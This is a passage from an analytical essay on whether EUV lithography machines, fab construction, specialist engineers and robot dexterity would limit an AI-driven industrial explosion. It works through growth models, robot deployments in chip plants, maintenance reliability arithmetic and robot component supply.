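Faster expansion at ASML would take time to have much effect on the total number of EUV machines. If ASML made 70 machines in 2026 and raised its output by 25% every year, it would make about 170 in 2030, 70% more than in the slower forecast. The total would then be about 850 machines instead of 700, an increase of only about a fifth.

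The interview notes also list the successive bottlenecks for AI computing: advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) in 2023, power and data centres in 2024–25, processor wafers and memory from 2026, and EUV machines in 2028–30. Each of the earlier bottlenecks lasted a year or two before another replaced it. This mildly supports the expectation of fast growth, although none of those earlier bottlenecks depended on a single manufacturer with thousands of specialised suppliers.

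Chips are scarce now. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on an earnings call quoted by Stratechery that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck and that they had arranged their power supply years ago. But a shortage like this would arise if toolmakers could not expand, and also if the industry had ordered too few fabs and tools a few years earlier.

### The exchange between Binder and his readers

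One reader of Binder's first post had long thought that doubling leading-edge chip production would plausibly be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be tricky. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted someone to analyse chips separately. Binder replied with the two reasons discussed earlier, chipmaking's small share of capital and the chance to order capacity in advance, and promised to check whether his broad sectors hid a chip bottleneck.

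The reader wasn't persuaded and replied that everything depended on whether a massive increase in spending could make up for the difficulty of scaling up such a complex sector with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling, when physical capital would be 16 times its present size.

Binder and the reader were partly addressing different questions, since Binder's reply concerns an economy that has already adjusted to rapid growth and the reader was worried about the transition. Binder's point about size also holds only if money can buy more capacity. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, semiconductors make up about half of a data centre's capital, but data centres account for only 0.5% of output, so even a large increase in chip prices would hardly slow growth. A hard limit on the number of EUV machines, however, could slow it a lot, like the special machine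 in the earlier example.

Another reader asked whether the sceptic meant leading-edge chips or chips in general, since EUV might be hard to scale up quickly while larger and older designs could be "very doable". The distinction matters because robots' motor controllers and many of their sensors can use older chips, which don't need EUV. A shortage of EUV machines therefore wouldn't stop factories from making robot bodies, but it could limit the computing that runs the AI controlling them.

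The limit that EUV machines place on the robot workforce may be quite loose. According to the notes on Patel's interview, 3.5 EUV machines are enough for one gigawatt of AI chips, and 700 could support at most 200 gigawatts. Binder assumes that a server draws about 12 kilowatts and does the thinking of about 130 people. On those figures, 200 gigawatts would do the thinking of about 2.2 billion people, so Coleman could be right about lithography but wrong about its effect on the rest of industry. If AI needed a thousand times more computing for the same work, however, 200 gigawatts would do the thinking of only about 2 million people, and EUV machines would limit the robot workforce severely.

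### What each side would expect to see

Slow growth in leading-edge capacity over the first two or three years would fit both views. Growth in later years, and some earlier signs from the toolmakers, should distinguish them. The table assumes that AI can already do the engineers' work and that demand for chips stays very high.

| What to watch | If equipment sets the pace | If chips don't stop rapid growth |
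|---|---|---|
| EUV machines delivered per year | Rise slowly, for example from 70 to 100 over four years | Rise severalfold within about five years and keep rising |
| Waiting times for chip tools | Stay long as orders grow | Lengthen at first, then shorten as toolmakers open new plants |
| Time a new leading-edge fab needs to reach good yields | Stays near one to two years | Falls well below a year |
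| Toolmakers' output once robots can do their manual work | Changes little | Rises quickly |
| Growth of leading-edge capacity after the third year | Stays below about 20% a year | Climbs far above 20% a year |

Some of this evidence would come early because, as Coleman points out, equipment orders and fab construction would be visible years before they affected the supply of chips. Orders would show only that customers wanted more machines. New optics plants and assembly halls at ASML and its suppliers would be better evidence that the toolmakers could deliver them.

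## The view that factories run by people carry the first years

People would have to build and staff the first new optics plants and assembly halls, because hardly any capable robots would exist yet. The same may be true of industry as a whole. On this view, today's factories, suppliers and building crews do most of the early expansion, and robots gradually take over.

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into stages, and in the first, AI directs human workers. Binder expects a similar start. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and idle factories would reopen. He thinks the boom might well draw more people into factories.

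Davidson and Hadshar put human labour first because software spreads faster than machines. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of humanoid robots takes years, even after someone develops a perfect one. The workers and factories already exist, and most factory equipment suits human hands.

Industries run by people can also grow quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, or grown about 41% a year. That is more than twice the highest rate Coleman expects for leading-edge chips, though the makers of those products could probably choose among more equipment suppliers than a leading-edge fab can.

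### AI-directed human labour

AI-directed human labour means people doing physical work under detailed instructions from AI systems. In Forethought's example, workers wear phones or other sensors so that an AI can watch and listen to them and advise them during the work. The AI also uses what it learns from many workers to improve the whole factory's methods, and coordinates large projects by adjusting the plan as people finish their tasks. It could tell a pipefitter who had never been inside a fab which of a tool's 50 connections to fit next, and warn them about a wrong seal before they closed the joint.

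Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the version of their note on an online forum adds that it could happen "within a few years". They multiply three gains:

- **More productive workers: about 2 times.** US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above it, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. Another study gives 1.9 times.
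- **Better-run organisations: about 3 times.** A firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI without robots can't quickly improve a firm's equipment.
- **More manual workers: about 2 times.** Many people whose office work AI has taken over would move to manual jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They are uncertain about the size of each gain, and they allow that AI could make people better than today's best workers.

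Multiplying the gains probably gives too high a figure even for ordinary industry. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so the estimate counts part of the gain twice. Extra workers also need machines. Twice as many people, each twice as productive, supply four times as much labour, but without new machines output rises only by a factor of 2.5, according to the Cobb–Douglas formula from the previous section with labour at two-thirds of costs. Including the full gain from better organisation brings the total to a factor of about 7.5.

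In a working leading-edge fab the gain would be far smaller. Tools process wafers without operators, so a technician who works twice as fast mainly shortens repairs. If tools stand idle 15% of the time, eliminating every stoppage would raise output by 18%. Also raising yield from 70% to 75%, as in the earlier example, would bring the total gain to about 26%. Doubling the number of technicians would add little more, because the number of tools would be the same.

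Better organisation would add little at the leading firms either, since the threefold gain comes from average firms catching up with the best. TSMC already leads in advanced chips, and ASML has no competitor in EUV to learn from. TSMC's weaker rivals might gain more.

There is much more room for improvement in building fabs. By Exyte's count, projects built by people take half as long in Taiwan as in the United States, although permits account for some of the difference. More workers would help too, because TSMC's Arizona expansion has been short of them. ASML's 5,100 suppliers must include many fairly ordinary firms, for which Davidson and Hadshar's averages may be about right. AI-directed labour would therefore probably relieve shortages of pipefitters, valves and cables well before it relieved a shortage of EUV optics.

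### How the existing economy starts the robot-run one

Binder uses a simple formula to estimate how long the human-run economy would need to get the autonomous sector going. The autonomous sector's capital, K, grows in two ways. The sector reinvests everything it can, which makes its capital grow at the von Neumann rate g, and the existing economy gives it a share s of its own yearly output Y:

**dK/dt = gK + sY**

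If the sector starts with nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is:

**K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)**

Let k be the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Once K reaches kY, the autonomous sector produces as much as the existing economy, so total output has doubled. Setting K equal to kY and solving for the time gives:

**t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)**

US investment in buildings, equipment and other physical capital is about 13% of GDP. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for s, because most of the remaining output is consumer goods and services that a robot-run sector couldn't use. A reasonable value for k is 3, since *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses that as the initial ratio of capital to output in its simulations. With g at 0.6 a year, gk/s is 1.8/0.13, or 13.8. Adding 1 gives 14.8, which has a natural logarithm of 2.7, and dividing that by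 0.6 gives 4.5 years. Binder's figure for a 13% share is about five years.

| Share of output invested in the autonomous sector | g = 0.3 a year | g = 0.6 a year | g = 1.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

*Time until total output doubles, with k = 3.*

When g is 0.6, cutting the investment share from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, makes the wait less than three times as long. The share only determines the sector's starting size, and halving it adds about one doubling time, or 14 months, to the wait. The growth rate matters more because it determines how long every doubling takes.

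In this formula, with g at 0.6, the autonomous sector's own reinvestment overtakes the contribution from the existing economy after 14 months, when the sector produces about 7% as much as that economy. But this assumes that from the first day the sector can make every kind of machine it needs. If it could make none of them, g would be zero and a 13% share would take 23 years to double output. A sector that could make everything except EUV machines would be somewhere in between. Its robots and buildings could multiply quickly, but its stock of EUV machines would grow only as fast as ASML delivered them.

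### Why the first doubling takes longest

Binder's more detailed model of the transition divides the US economy into 71 sectors, each of which can produce only as much as its existing plant allows. An imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's plant to use and what new plant to build, to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible while people consume at least as much as they do today.

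The planner starts with too few factories that make machines, metals and buildings, because a country gains little from extra factories without workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, as Binder explains. Machine builders account for only about 1% of output, and they must first use much of what they make to expand.

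In the model, machinery and basic metals double within months because they start small. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors to grow. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is little other capacity to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because everything needs energy.

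If new plant starts work immediately, utilities double in 4.1 to 4.3 years at today's operating hours. With factories running round the clock, utilities double in 2.4 years, quadruple in 3.8 and reach eight times their present size in 4.9. By then the mix of industries is close to the mix that grows fastest.

The round-the-clock figures probably depend on human labour at first, because the model starts with almost no robots and reaches about 20 million only around the fourth year. Until then, people would have to work many of the extra shifts, and former office workers directed by AI might fill them. Leading-edge fabs would gain little from extra shifts because they generally run day and night already, but some of their suppliers could add them.

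More realistic assumptions about saving and delays add a couple of years. If consumption stayed at today's level, the economy would be reinvesting close to 90% of its output by the fourth year, and Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. He therefore also limits the share that can be reinvested, and adds a delay between paying for new plant and using it.

| Largest share of output reinvested | Delay before new plant starts work | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
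|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years more |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years more |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years more |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years more |

*All cases assume round-the-clock operation.*

Raising the reinvested share above about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the factories that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can. Coleman makes a similar argument about chip tools, but in Binder's model the limit loosens as soon as the machine builders have multiplied.

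Scrapping buildings and equipment that the new economy doesn't need would hardly help. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of both, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder let the planner demolish some of it and reuse the materials and machinery. Even when he assumed the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the value, utilities doubled only a few months sooner. People still use most of these buildings, and houses contain little that is useful in a factory.

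Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about converting existing factories, but they are writing about robots. They expect factories that now make other products to switch to making robots, which would delay the need for new factories until robots are much better. Both views can be right, because converting a few car plants might multiply robot output without noticeably increasing the electricity supply. No comparable group of factories could switch to making EUV machines.

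The 71-sector model can't show whether chip tools would delay the transition, because Binder keeps net exports at their present level and assumes domestic industry can supply everything beyond today's production, including lithography machines. The model therefore gives a plausible pace for steel, buildings and power, but it assumes away the main difficulty with leading-edge chips.

Binder names two other simplifications, which work in opposite directions. The first is that automation is mature from the start, with no period in which investors hesitate and robot crews learn to build. The second is that the starting point is today's economy, although industry will probably have shifted some way towards machinery and automation by the time AI can automate everything.

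### The last tasks that need people

Even very capable robots might leave a few physical tasks to people for a long time. Jones and Tonetti argue that such tasks, which they call weak links, can hold back the whole economy. They combine the tasks in a standard formula:

**Y = (Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, aᵢ is its weight, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Their main value is ½, which simplifies the formula to:

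**1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ**

A train's average speed follows the same rule. If a train covered 95% of its route instantly and the last 5% at its old speed, the trip would take a twentieth of the original time, and no change to the first 95% could shorten it further.

Unlimited automation of tasks that account for a share c of costs multiplies output by (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ)), if nothing else changes. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at ½, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Automating all office and other mental work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise output by 50%. If people still had to do 5% of tasks, output could rise twentyfold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

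The twentyfold growth that Binder thinks possible in the same case depends instead on freed workers moving to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti keep the number of people on those tasks fixed in their calculation and let machines make up for some of the shortage. The table combines the two assumptions for a simple economy in which people start out spread evenly across all tasks.

| | Freed workers can do the remaining tasks | Freed workers can't do them |
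|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed in fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 20 times | No increase |
| Other tasks can partly make up for them (σ = ½) | 400 times | 20 times |

*Largest increase in output when machines do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts.*

So the two works disagree more about how soon machines could take over the last few human tasks than about how much those tasks would limit output. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate a gradual process in which automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

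These dates are weak evidence about an economy that already has AI and robots able to do almost everything, because the simulations assume that automation spreads as it has in the past. The results are also preliminary, and the measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT. The historical finding is still useful. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if the range of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, however much the existing machines improved. In chipmaking, too, better machines for the jobs already automated might help much less than automating hookup or tool assembly.

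Which tasks remain also matters. In a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Pascual Restrepo describes an economy with enough computing to automate all the work that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some other work, which he calls accessory. Childcare could stay human without slowing factory construction, but leaving the installation of lithography machines to people would slow it.

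### When the remaining tasks need specialists

Binder's assumption works well for much of fab construction, because people from other trades could join the building crews with some training and AI guidance.

It is much less convincing for the engineers who install and adjust chip tools, because an EUV machine can't print anything until someone has adjusted it. If hardly anyone else can do this work, chip output is close to the "no increase" case in the table, however many people are looking for jobs.

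How long that lasts depends on how quickly specialists can train others. Toolmakers planned to send at least 1,500 engineers to Samsung's fab in Taylor. If the world has 15,000 such engineers and each new fab needs 1,500 of them for a year, they can equip ten fabs a year. If each engineer trains one newcomer every two years, that number doubles every two years, and a twentyfold increase takes almost nine years. If training takes five years, the same increase takes almost 22. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the time that engineers lose to teaching.

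Binder expects that someone will probably have worked out how to automate the final tasks by the time the machine economy has grown twentyfold. That growth would take a little over six years on the fastest path in his transition model. But the shortage of specialists would start long before then, with the first wave of new fabs.

AI-directed labour might shorten the training a great deal. An AI system that could do any remote job would presumably know the engineering as well as a specialist, and could guide a less experienced person through the physical work. In two years, one engineer might then train three newcomers instead of one, and the number of engineers would double every year.

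But AI would need to know how specialists do the work. Forethought notes that companies have far fewer records of physical tasks than of office work, and that such data is expensive to collect. Some of this knowledge may not be written down at all. Blaschitz gives the example of Taiwanese building crews, who know things that are not in their drawings. ASML and other toolmakers could start recording their engineers at work years before robots were ready to replace them. If the toolmakers waited, AI systems would have to learn from those engineers just when every new fab needed them.

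## Whether robots can build fabs and maintain their tools

An AI system that knew everything a specialist knows would still need a robot with good enough hands to do the work. Robots already do some jobs in fabs, but most involve looking at things or carrying them.

Maintenance robots would add little to the output of a working fab, as Coleman argues, but no fab can run without people until such robots exist. Construction robots could also speed up growth. In January 2026, Tim Archer, chief executive of the toolmaker Lam Research, told investors that a shortage of cleanroom space was limiting spending on chip tools, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

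### What the hands have to do

Gases have to reach the chipmaking tools almost perfectly pure, so the stainless-steel pipes that carry them must be joined carefully. A pipefitter measures the route, cuts the tube square, removes the burrs without letting metal shavings fall inside, and clamps the two ends into a welding head, which carries an electrode around the joint. Argon flows through the tube during welding to keep out oxygen, which would leave a rough oxide inside that can later shed particles and is hard to see from outside. A machine therefore already makes the weld, but people do the measuring, fitting and clamping, and hardly any two routes are the same.

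Mistakes with ducts and cables usually cost less to fix. Electricians can test a cable before they switch on the power, and a leaking duct may need only a new seal. But a cable bends and twists as the installer pulls it, cable trays often run overhead among other crews' pipes, and the site changes every day.

Moving a chip tool into a fab requires both heavy lifting and fine positioning. Riggers roll the modules, which can weigh several tonnes, across the cleanroom, level them and join them together. Other crews then make the 50 or so connections. Dropping a module could cost millions of dollars and mean waiting months for a new one.

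Maintenance is mostly finer work. An etching tool removes material from a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a sealed chamber. The plasma leaves residue on the chamber's walls and wears away the rings around the wafer. To service the chamber, a technician flushes out the toxic gases, lifts the lid and takes out the worn rings. The technician then wipes the walls with solvent and lint-free cloths, because a single fibre left behind can spoil wafers. The residue varies, so the technician has to judge by eye and touch how hard to rub. After fitting new rings and seals and closing the chamber, the technician pumps out the air, checks for leaks and runs test wafers until they come out with few enough particles.

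Many of the seals are O-rings, rubber loops that sit in a groove and keep air out of the vacuum. An O-ring can twist or stretch as it goes in, and people notice this partly by feel. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Warner, the Samsung engineer who named O-rings and screws as hard for robots, said that human hands have 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and that most robot hands have fewer. *Humanoid robots*, an article by the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, describes a dexterous robot hand with six degrees of freedom.

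The vacuum pumps are usually in the sub-fab, the cramped space beneath the cleanroom. To replace one, technicians isolate it from the tool, disconnect pipes that may contain toxic residue, and roll the heavy pump out. This takes strength and protective clothing more than dexterity, so robots might be able to replace pumps before they can maintain etch chambers, provided they can get close enough.

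### What robots already do in fabs

Lam's Dextro comes closest to doing a technician's work in a production fab. It is a cobot, a robot that works alongside people. Lam launched it in 2024, and it installs, secures and cleans parts that wear out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. By the end of 2025 it could service six types of Lam tool. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* puts the number at eight in the first quarter of 2026, when Lam also introduced a smaller version with ten times the computing power.

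On Lam's next call, Archer said that the number of preventive maintenance tasks Dextro could automate had doubled since the start of 2026. StatementDog's transcript of the call, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, doesn't include the number in that passage. If Dextro could now do 5% of all maintenance tasks, four more doublings would bring it to 80%, which would take two to three years at the recent pace. But Lam has presumably started with the easier and more frequent tasks, so the later doublings should be harder.

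Archer also told investors that tools serviced by Dextro more often work properly at the first attempt, are available more of the time and produce more, and that some customers had seen better yields. He gave no figures, and Lam sells the robot, so his claims are weaker evidence than a published comparison with technicians would be. The gains are still plausible, because a robot arm can tighten every bolt the same way each time.

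Deployment is small so far. Lam's tools contain more than 100,000 chambers worldwide, and Archer said the company was still in the very early stages of introducing Dextro and its related software. Lam also keeps hiring, and added about 300 employees in the last quarter of 2025, mainly field staff and researchers, for a total of about 19,700. Semiconductor Engineering points out that cobots don't replace staff because they depend on human direction.

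Robots have a better measured record in inspection. Two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots completed more than 90,000 inspections in the sub-fabs of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in Singapore between April and November 2026. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that they walked nearly 900 kilometres and that 99% of their missions succeeded. GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections onto the robots in two weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*. Spot can detect a leaking pump but doesn't replace it. Its failures are also easy to recover from, since it can usually walk the route again.

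Other chipmakers are still preparing. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots in September 2026, and its first target is probably equipment maintenance. The team is reportedly working out where robots would travel, where they would work and how to store parts for them. Component positions and maintenance procedures differ from tool to tool, so Samsung has to standardise the procedures before it can use robots. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs should still be easier to automate than places where general-purpose humanoids work, because a fab's routes, equipment and surroundings are fixed.

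Robots from one company also have to work with tools and software from others. Hirabara announced that SEMI's Japanese branch, which already has a group on robot communication, has started one on the safety of mobile maintenance robots. Adrien Plouffe, an automation engineer at GlobalFoundries, called integration between systems the biggest challenge, and a manager at the robot maker Kuka said that few integrators understood both mobile robots and chipmaking. AI systems able to do any remote job could presumably do most of that integration work, but they would still need a suitable robot hand to fit an O-ring.

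### Humanoids in chip plants

Oversonic Robotics (2025) announced that it would supply STMicroelectronics (ST) with humanoid robots for production and logistics, and that the first was already at ST's packaging and test plant in Malta. ST reportedly plans to have more than 100 by the end of 2027. ST executive Fabio Gualandris says in Amadore's *StMicroelectronics brings humanoids to chip factories* that the robots' jobs include using dangerous chemicals to clean machine parts that are still hot. This is maintenance work, but ST has published no success rate for it.

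ST's other demonstration is less relevant to new fabs. Its head of manufacturing, Thomas Morgenstern, showed a video of a humanoid loading a wafer carrier into a machine. Leading-edge fabs already do this with overhead transport, as Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* points out. A humanoid makes sense in an old fab because it can use machines designed for people, so the fab doesn't need a large rebuild.

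ST's figures allow a rough check on the costs in Binder's model. Morgenstern said one humanoid could replace three out of four shifts, according to Fine Day Radio's *European chipmaker plans robot workers to save jobs at manufacturing plants*. Amadore puts a prototype at about €140,000 and an industrial version at less than €70,000–80,000. At the industrial price, that is roughly €25,000 for each worker replaced. Binder's assumptions come to $7,500 per worker, or $75,000 in his tenfold case, so ST's expected cost is between the two if the robots can do the work of three shifts.

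Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 humanoids from the Chinese company UBTECH and plans to put them on its production lines, according to Chinese press reports cited in Dallas Innovates' *Texas Instruments To Deploy Humanoid Robots on Its Chip Production Lines*. UBTECH claims that the robot's hands can carry 33 pounds (15 kilograms) and that it can change its own battery in three minutes, which would let it work around the clock. Neither claim shows that it can do a technician's job. GlobalFoundries will begin testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs suit a humanoid.

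In a trial at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid picked up, carried and put down 60 containers an hour. It ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its attempts, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. At a success rate of exactly 90%, it would fail about once every ten minutes. This suggests how far a robot can be from working unattended, even at a fairly simple job. The trial doesn't show the limit of what robot hands can do, since research robots have handled more delicate objects than containers.

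### Robots on the building site

Construction robots have so far mostly taken over simple, repetitive jobs. Hilti sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital plan, and Dusty Robotics makes one that prints layouts on the floor for crews to follow. These jobs require accurate positioning but little sense of touch. Fitting pipes and connecting chip tools is much harder, and no company appears to have shown robots doing a complete hookup.

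The number of robots needed to build a fab would depend on their speed. A robot working 8,000 hours a year at human speed would do 16,000 hours of work in two years, so 1,900 to 2,500 robots could do Exyte's 30 to 40 million hours in that time. At a third of human speed, the same work would take 5,600 to 7,500 robots.

Builders could reduce this by moving work off the site. Contractors already assemble some sections of pipe and cable in workshops, where the light is good and the same shapes repeat. A fixed robot could make many of these sections without having to walk, climb or navigate around other crews. Somebody would still have to bring the sections to the fab and join them, often in awkward places, but they would have fewer joints to make there.

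### Fifty steps in a row

Servicing a chamber takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a job has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each with probability 99%, it completes 60.5% of jobs without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes 95.1%, and at 90%, about one in 200.

These figures assume that the robot never corrects a mistake. In reality, if it notices that a screw has missed its hole, it can try again. What matters then is the share of mistakes that it can't put right, either because it doesn't notice them or because they have already damaged something. Call this share f, and let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt then has three possible results:

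- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails beyond repair, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It fails in a way that the robot notices and can undo, and the robot tries again.

If the robot keeps trying until the step has either succeeded or failed beyond repair, the step succeeds with probability:

**p / (p + (1 − p)f)**

For a job with 50 steps, the robot completes the following share of jobs.

| Success per attempt | No mistakes corrected | Half corrected | 90% corrected | 99% corrected |
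|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 57.6% | 94.6% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 77.7% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time but can correct 99% of its mistakes does almost as well as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and corrects none. The extra attempts add only about 11% to the first robot's time. Better cameras, force sensors and tests might therefore improve a maintenance robot as much as a better hand would.

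The formula treats each attempt as independent, which is too optimistic. A robot that can't see a screw behind a cable will probably miss it the second time too, unless it moves the cable.

The share of mistakes that a robot can correct also differs between jobs. After pipe work, a leak test finds most bad joints, and the crew can cut them out and weld again. If robots got 1% of a large fab's 100,000 connections wrong, there would be 1,000 bad ones, but tests that caught 99% of those would leave ten. A fibre left in an etch chamber is worse because it passes the leak test and may show up only on the test wafers. The technician then has to open the chamber again. The wrong grade of seal might pass every test and fail weeks later. This suggests that robots will become useful for pipes and cables while they still make too many mistakes to work on chambers.

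Even a high success rate leaves many failures in a large fab. If each of its 2,000 tools needed one 50-step service a month, there would be 24,000 services a year. At a success rate of 95.1%, about 1,200 would fail, or more than three a day. At 99.5%, about 120 would fail. Technicians make mistakes too, as Lam implies when it claims that its robot gets more services right the first time. A robot only has to do as well as technicians do, but a fab with no people also needs a robot that can deal with the failures.

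### Ways to manage without a human-like hand

Warner considers more flexible hands one of the last major hurdles. But people often do skilled work when their hands are restricted. Technicians wear gloves in the cleanroom, and ST's staff had to wear heavy protective equipment to clean hot parts. A simple gripper with good software and a few purpose-made attachments might therefore be enough for many jobs. Dextro's progress supports this, since Lam has extended it to more tools and tasks without waiting for a robot hand as good as a person's. But someone has to prepare the robot for each type of tool. Eight types is a small share of those in a fab, and other toolmakers would have to do the same work for their own tools. Better AI could shorten the preparation considerably, particularly if it could learn a new procedure from the tool's design files and a few demonstrations.

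Toolmakers could also redesign the tools for robots by replacing loose O-rings with seals already mounted in a rigid frame, using latches instead of rows of screws, and leaving space for a robot arm. DeukYong Yun of the chip-packaging company Amkor told Semiconductor Engineering that fully autonomous robots would require rethinking fab layouts too. Redesign takes time because a new part can affect the process inside the chamber, so fabs have to test it on wafers first.

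Redesign helps more when the industry grows quickly. If the number of tools doubled every year, seven-eighths of them would be less than three years old after three years, and most could have the new design. If the number grew by 14% a year, only about a third would be that new. Redesign would help least in the future Coleman expects, where slow growth would leave robots with mostly old tools to maintain.

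Remote operation would let a person control the robot from elsewhere. One specialist could work in Arizona in the morning and Taiwan in the afternoon without travelling, which would relieve the shortage of people who can install and adjust chip tools. Remote operation would also produce recordings that AI could learn from. But the work would still take a specialist's time. ST has rejected remote control for its humanoids for now, saying the technology is still years from being ready. It was also cautious about security, since a humanoid in a chip plant has sensors, software and possible access to sensitive processes, and a remote connection could add to that risk.

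Remote operators could save much more labour by helping only when a robot gets stuck. A robot that failed every ten minutes and needed two minutes of help would take up a sixth of an operator's time, so one person could look after six robots at most. If it failed only every ten hours, one person could look after about 300. Some human labour would always remain, though, and if the number of robots doubled every year, the help each robot needed would have to halve every year for the same operators to keep up.

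### A test

Remote operation can also show whether a robot is limited by its hands or its software. A skilled technician in another room could use the robot to service an etch chamber. If the technician succeeded, the robot's hands would be good enough and only its software would need to improve. Better AI alone wouldn't be enough if the technician couldn't complete a step such as seating an O-ring.

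To test whether robots can maintain a fab, a chipmaker could take several hundred chambers of the same type and assign them at random to robots or technicians for a year. Nobody would enter the robots' area or control them remotely, and the robots would handle unexpected faults as well as planned services. The chipmaker would compare how often each group got a service right the first time, how long the chambers stood idle, and how many wafers were lost. About 300 services in a row without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the robots' failure rate was below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 in a row without a failure.

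The robots should also have to unpack a tool, move it into place and connect it, and their work should pass the same leak and purity tests as a human crew's. At least one tool should be a model they have never serviced. If they could learn to service it within days, robots could spread through the world's fabs about as fast as factories could make them. If every new model took a year of preparation, people would still maintain many tools long after robots had learned to service the first ones.

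## How fast existing factories could produce robots and machine tools

Even robots that could learn any fab job within days would matter little if factories made only a few thousand a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, without superintelligent AI and mostly without help from the robots themselves.

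### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 in 2026 and, by Denain and Rivière's extrapolation, 75 million in 2031. They don't trust this trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Orders from factories are still small. Dnistran reported in *Forget Tesla’s Optimus* in March 2026 that Renault was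 deploying 350 humanoids at its electric-car plant in Douai, France.

The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since customers buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers have also cut prices to more than 90% below those of Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are an old product with an established market, so their slow growth probably reflects demand from factories and is weak evidence of how many the makers could produce.

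### Why gearboxes run out first

An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. With a 100-to-1 reducer, the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor but with 100 times the torque, minus losses to friction. Humanoids typically contain 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière find which component would run out first by dividing the world's yearly output of each component by the number used in one robot. They assume a fairly cheap humanoid robot without very dexterous hands.

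| Type of reducer | Typical place in the robot | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

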